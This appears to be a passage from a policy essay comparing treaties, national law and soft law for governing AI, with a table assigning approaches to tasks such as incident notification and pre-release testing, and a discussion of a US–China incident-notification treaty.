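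A binding rule is worth its drawbacks when a country can gain a lot by cheating, a single breach can harm everyone, and other countries can detect the breach. If breaches can't be detected, a treaty may leave honest countries worse off, since they keep to the limits while others secretly exceed them. In that case, countries should improve verification before agreeing to binding limits.

National law is the most practical way to compel developers when a government has power over them or their markets and an international agreement is years away. Its main fault is that each government protects its own citizens first. US officials, for example, could clear a model for release without considering its effects on a hospital in Kenya.

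| Task | Better approach in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an AI incident | Soft law | Nobody gains much by using a different definition |
| Testing models before release | National law, with tests agreed internationally | Developers gain time by skipping tests, but governments can block sales |
| Notifying other countries of a serious incident | Soft law now, then a short treaty | The duty is cheap and precise, and rivals both benefit |
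| Banning AI-designed biological weapons | Treaty, with national criminal law | Almost every state accepts the aim, though verification is weak |
| Pausing a model that crosses a danger threshold | Treaty that includes the United States and China | A country that cheats could gain a large lead |

Notification is probably the easiest subject for a first treaty. The nuclear notification treaty took five months once governments wanted it, and the United States and China have already agreed in principle to tell each other about AI incidents. The two countries could first test the procedure voluntarily for a year and count how many notices arrived late. If most arrived on time, a treaty would mainly help keep the practice going when relations worsened or a new government took office.
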